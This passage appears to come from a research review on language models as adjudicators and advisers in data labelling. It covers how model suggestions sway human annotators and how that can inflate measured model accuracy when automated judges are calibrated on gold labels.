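*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.4 settles disagreements between physicians. Five emergency physicians rated how urgently each patient needed care, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). On 217 cases, their agreement was very low (alpha = 0.041). GPT-5.4 first rated these cases alone. It was then given the physicians' ratings and told to identify the cause of the disagreement and choose one label.

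When shown the ratings, GPT-5.4 changed its label on 70 of the 217 cases (32%). Nearly all the changes cancelled out in the label totals, with D chosen four fewer times, A two more times, and B and C one more time each.

These changes matter to a dataset builder because about a third of the gold labels would depend on whether the prompt included the annotators' answers. A researcher who only wants to know how many patients need urgent care could ignore them. If a model adjudicating harmful content changed 35 posts from "allowed" to "violates" and another 35 the other way, the share of violations would stay the same, but a classifier would be trained on different labels for 70 posts. A team should therefore compare a model's decisions item by item under several versions of the prompt, and mark as unsettled any item whose label changes.

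It is unclear how many of the 70 changes the physicians' ratings caused. The model's original label was its most common answer in five runs, and on cases this ambiguous some answers would probably have changed in another run even without the ratings. In 77 of the 165 cases that had a most common rating, the model chose a different label.

A model can explain a disagreement well and still choose a label that an expert rejects. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases rated the model's explanations of the disagreements 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its label in only 10 cases. The reviewer agreed with the physicians' median rating in only six.

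A model that is accurate on ordinary items may still be a poor adjudicator. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Models matched the most common human label much less often when fewer of the five had chosen it, so they did worst on disputed items, which are the kind an adjudicator gets.

Models also tend to pick a side on questions that divide people. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions without a consensus answer, such as moral dilemmas. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but they picked a winner far more often when they judged two short arguments for opposite answers, even though the prompt allowed a tie. The quality of the reasoning and presentation influenced their choice, so an annotator who writes better notes might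 win more disputes. Models rarely chose a neutral answer unless the prompt offered one, so a model adjudicator needs an explicit option to abstain.

A direct test of models as adjudicators of harmful content would give the same disputed posts to a model and an expert, then have other experts judge both decisions without knowing who made them. None of the harmful-content studies discussed here does this, and the closest results differ. In Ocampo and colleagues' study, the model's own label contradicted the human judge's decision in 82% of disputes. In Weber and colleagues' study, people preferred GPT-4o's label to the original one in most disputes. GPT-4o may be the better model, and the labels it was compared with may have been worse. But in both studies the model labelled each text without seeing the other label, which is a different task from adjudication and easier to set up.

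### The model as adviser

When a language model acts as an adviser, a person makes the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends this role for cases that involve cultural context or ambiguous intent. It describes LLM-Mod, a system whose verdicts could be inconsistent but which was good at pointing out problematic passages and defining key terms. An adjudicator who immediately sees the relevant clause of a long policy might save time and overlook less.

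In one experiment, however, a language model's suggestions did not save annotators time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. On the main dataset, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

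With the suggestions, the overlap between the crowd's majority labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Because the workers all saw the same suggestions, they also agreed with each other more often, which a reader could mistake for better labelling.

Experts are probably harder to sway than crowdworkers, but they aren't immune. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with a model's estimate. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study can't rule out because no group repeated the task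 without advice. More experienced experts relied on the model less. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

These experiments tested labels and numbers, and there is much less evidence about stated reasons. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts judged what features inside a model respond to. One read a summary of other models' explanations before looking at the examples, and it influenced her or him to change three labels. The two who formed their own view first did not show this bias. In *AcuityBench*, the physician who reviewed GPT-5.4's reasoning praised it but still rejected half the labels. This suggests that experts can judge a model's reasoning separately from its labels, but the evidence comes from one person who was assessing a model rather than settling disputes.

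The adjudicators in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) read two models' reasons while they reviewed disputed labels for made-up content. The models' measured accuracy rose afterwards. No comparison group judged the same items without the reasons, so the study can't show whether the reasons corrected the adjudicators or misled them. The tie-break also favoured the models. If the two adjudicators couldn't agree, the label came from a vote of five: the original label, the two adjudicators and the two models. On a yes/no question, if the models agreed, their answer needed only one adjudicator's vote to become the label.

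Whether advice improves the labels depends on how well the expert distinguishes good advice from bad. Let a be her error rate on disputes without help and m the model's. If their errors are independent, advice helps only if:

(share of good corrections she accepts) × a(1 − m) > (share of bad ones she accepts) × m(1 − a)

Suppose she is wrong on 10% of disputes and the model on 20%. She must then accept good corrections at least 2.25 times as readily as bad ones. If she accepts half of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones, the results for yes/no labels are:

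| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels that are wrong | 10% | 10.5% |
| Model's accuracy measured against her labels | 74% | 82.5% |
| Model's true accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The labels get slightly worse while the model appears to improve. If the expert entered a provisional label before reading the advice, the team could count both kinds of change. The software could also show the relevant rule and the best argument for each side, and leave out the model's verdict.

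### Gold sets that calibrate automated judges

A model's influence on the labels matters more if the labels are used to build an automated judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds such a judge for chatbots' answers about the news. Senior experts explain in interviews how they judge these answers, and a small team turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts label a set of answers by these standards, and a senior expert adjudicates their disagreements. If a disagreement seems reasonable rather than the result of an unclear rule, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

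The developers then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the adjudicated labels as well as they can manage. They may change the judge to fit the labels but not the labels to fit the judge. This rule keeps them from "correcting" only the labels that count against it. On separate test sets, the results were:

| Label | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against adjudicated labels (F1) |
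|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Alpha and F1 measure different things, so these figures don't show whether the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. The judge largely agreed with the experts on which sources were bad (kappa 0.79), while two AI agents that had to invent their own criteria agreed with them far less (0.03 and 0.30). But the agents received neither the standards nor any expert labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from adjudication and how much from having a clear written rule.

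Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. A language model judge calibrated on an adjudicator's decisions applies her personal threshold to every answer it scores, not only to the disputes she settled. Having a second panel adjudicate part of the gold set would show how much the judge's scores depend on the choice of panel.

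In this scheme people write the gold labels. If a team short of experts let a model suggest the labels first, the calibration would become circular. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, though neither model had improved. Developers who calibrated a judge on the assisted labels would train it to repeat the suggesting model's mistakes, and evaluation against the same labels would count those mistakes as correct.

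Such a judge would probably also favour models related to the adviser, since models from the same family tend to make the same errors. A human adjudicator would never see the wrong suggestions that all the annotators had accepted. To detect the problem, a team can have experts label a random part of the gold set without seeing any model output and score the judge on that part separately. If its score there is much lower than on the rest, the team should calibrate and test the judge only on labels that people made unaided.
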